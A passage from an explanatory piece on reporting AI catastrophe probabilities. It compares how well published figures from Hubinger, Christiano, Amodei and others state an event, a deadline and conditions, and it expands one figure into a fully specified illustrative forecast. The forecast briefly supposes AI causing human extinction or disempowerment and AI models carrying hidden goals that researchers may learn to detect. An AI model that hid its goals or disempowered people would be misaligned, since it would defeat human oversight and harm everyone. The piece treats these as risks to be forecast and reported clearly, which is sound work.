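| Hubinger's post | Yes | More than 10% | Not stated | Not stated |
| IPCC scales | Yes | A range, or no probability if evidence is weak | Yes | Yes, through emissions scenarios |
| Doomsday Clock | No | No | No | Yes, in the written statement |
| Christiano's statement | An event but no deadline | Only roughly | No | Improve alignment first |
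| Amodei's two paths | No | "Very low" or above 10% | No | Cooperate and slow down |
| Reactor study's summary | Yes | Yes | Too little | No |

### One headline figure, rewritten

AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, is a good model for reporting a catastrophic risk, and it forecasts human disempowerment separately. A person could report a p(doom) in much the same way, with a defined event, a deadline, a range and an explanation of what would change the figure.

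The table below expands Hubinger's figure into a full report by an imaginary forecaster. All the numbers in the right-hand column are illustrative, not Hubinger's.

| Part of the report | Hubinger's post | Full report, with illustrative values |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills all humans | AI is the main cause of every human's death; permanent disempowerment with survivors has a separate 10% chance |
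| Deadline | Within the next decade | By 9 September 2036 |
| Condition | Not stated | 16% if companies keep up their present pace and 4% if governments enforce a slowdown, which has a one in three chance |
| Probability and range | More than 10% | 12% overall, with anything from 3% to 30% seeming reasonable |
| Basis | Self-improvement may produce superintelligence, and Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning it | The same worries, weighed by personal judgment, with no past cases or tested model; low confidence |
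| What would change it | Not stated | A reliable way for outside researchers to find hidden goals in AI models by the end of 2029, which has a 30% chance; the total would fall to 5% with it and rise to 15% without it |

Readers can check these numbers against one another. A one-in-three chance of 4% and a two-in-three chance of 16% average out to 12%, as do a 30% chance of 5% and a 70% chance of 15%. If the forecaster still says 12% in 2030 after researchers have failed to find a reliable test, readers can ask what else has changed.

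As with the treaty in the earlier example, the two figures in the "condition" row may not show what a slowdown would cause, so the forecaster should estimate that effect separately.

A newspaper could report in one sentence that, in this forecaster's judgment, AI has a 16% chance of killing everyone by September 2036 if companies keep up their present pace, and a 4% chance if governments slow them down. A journalist who repeats both numbers will have to repeat the conditions too, because without them readers couldn't tell what each number refers to.
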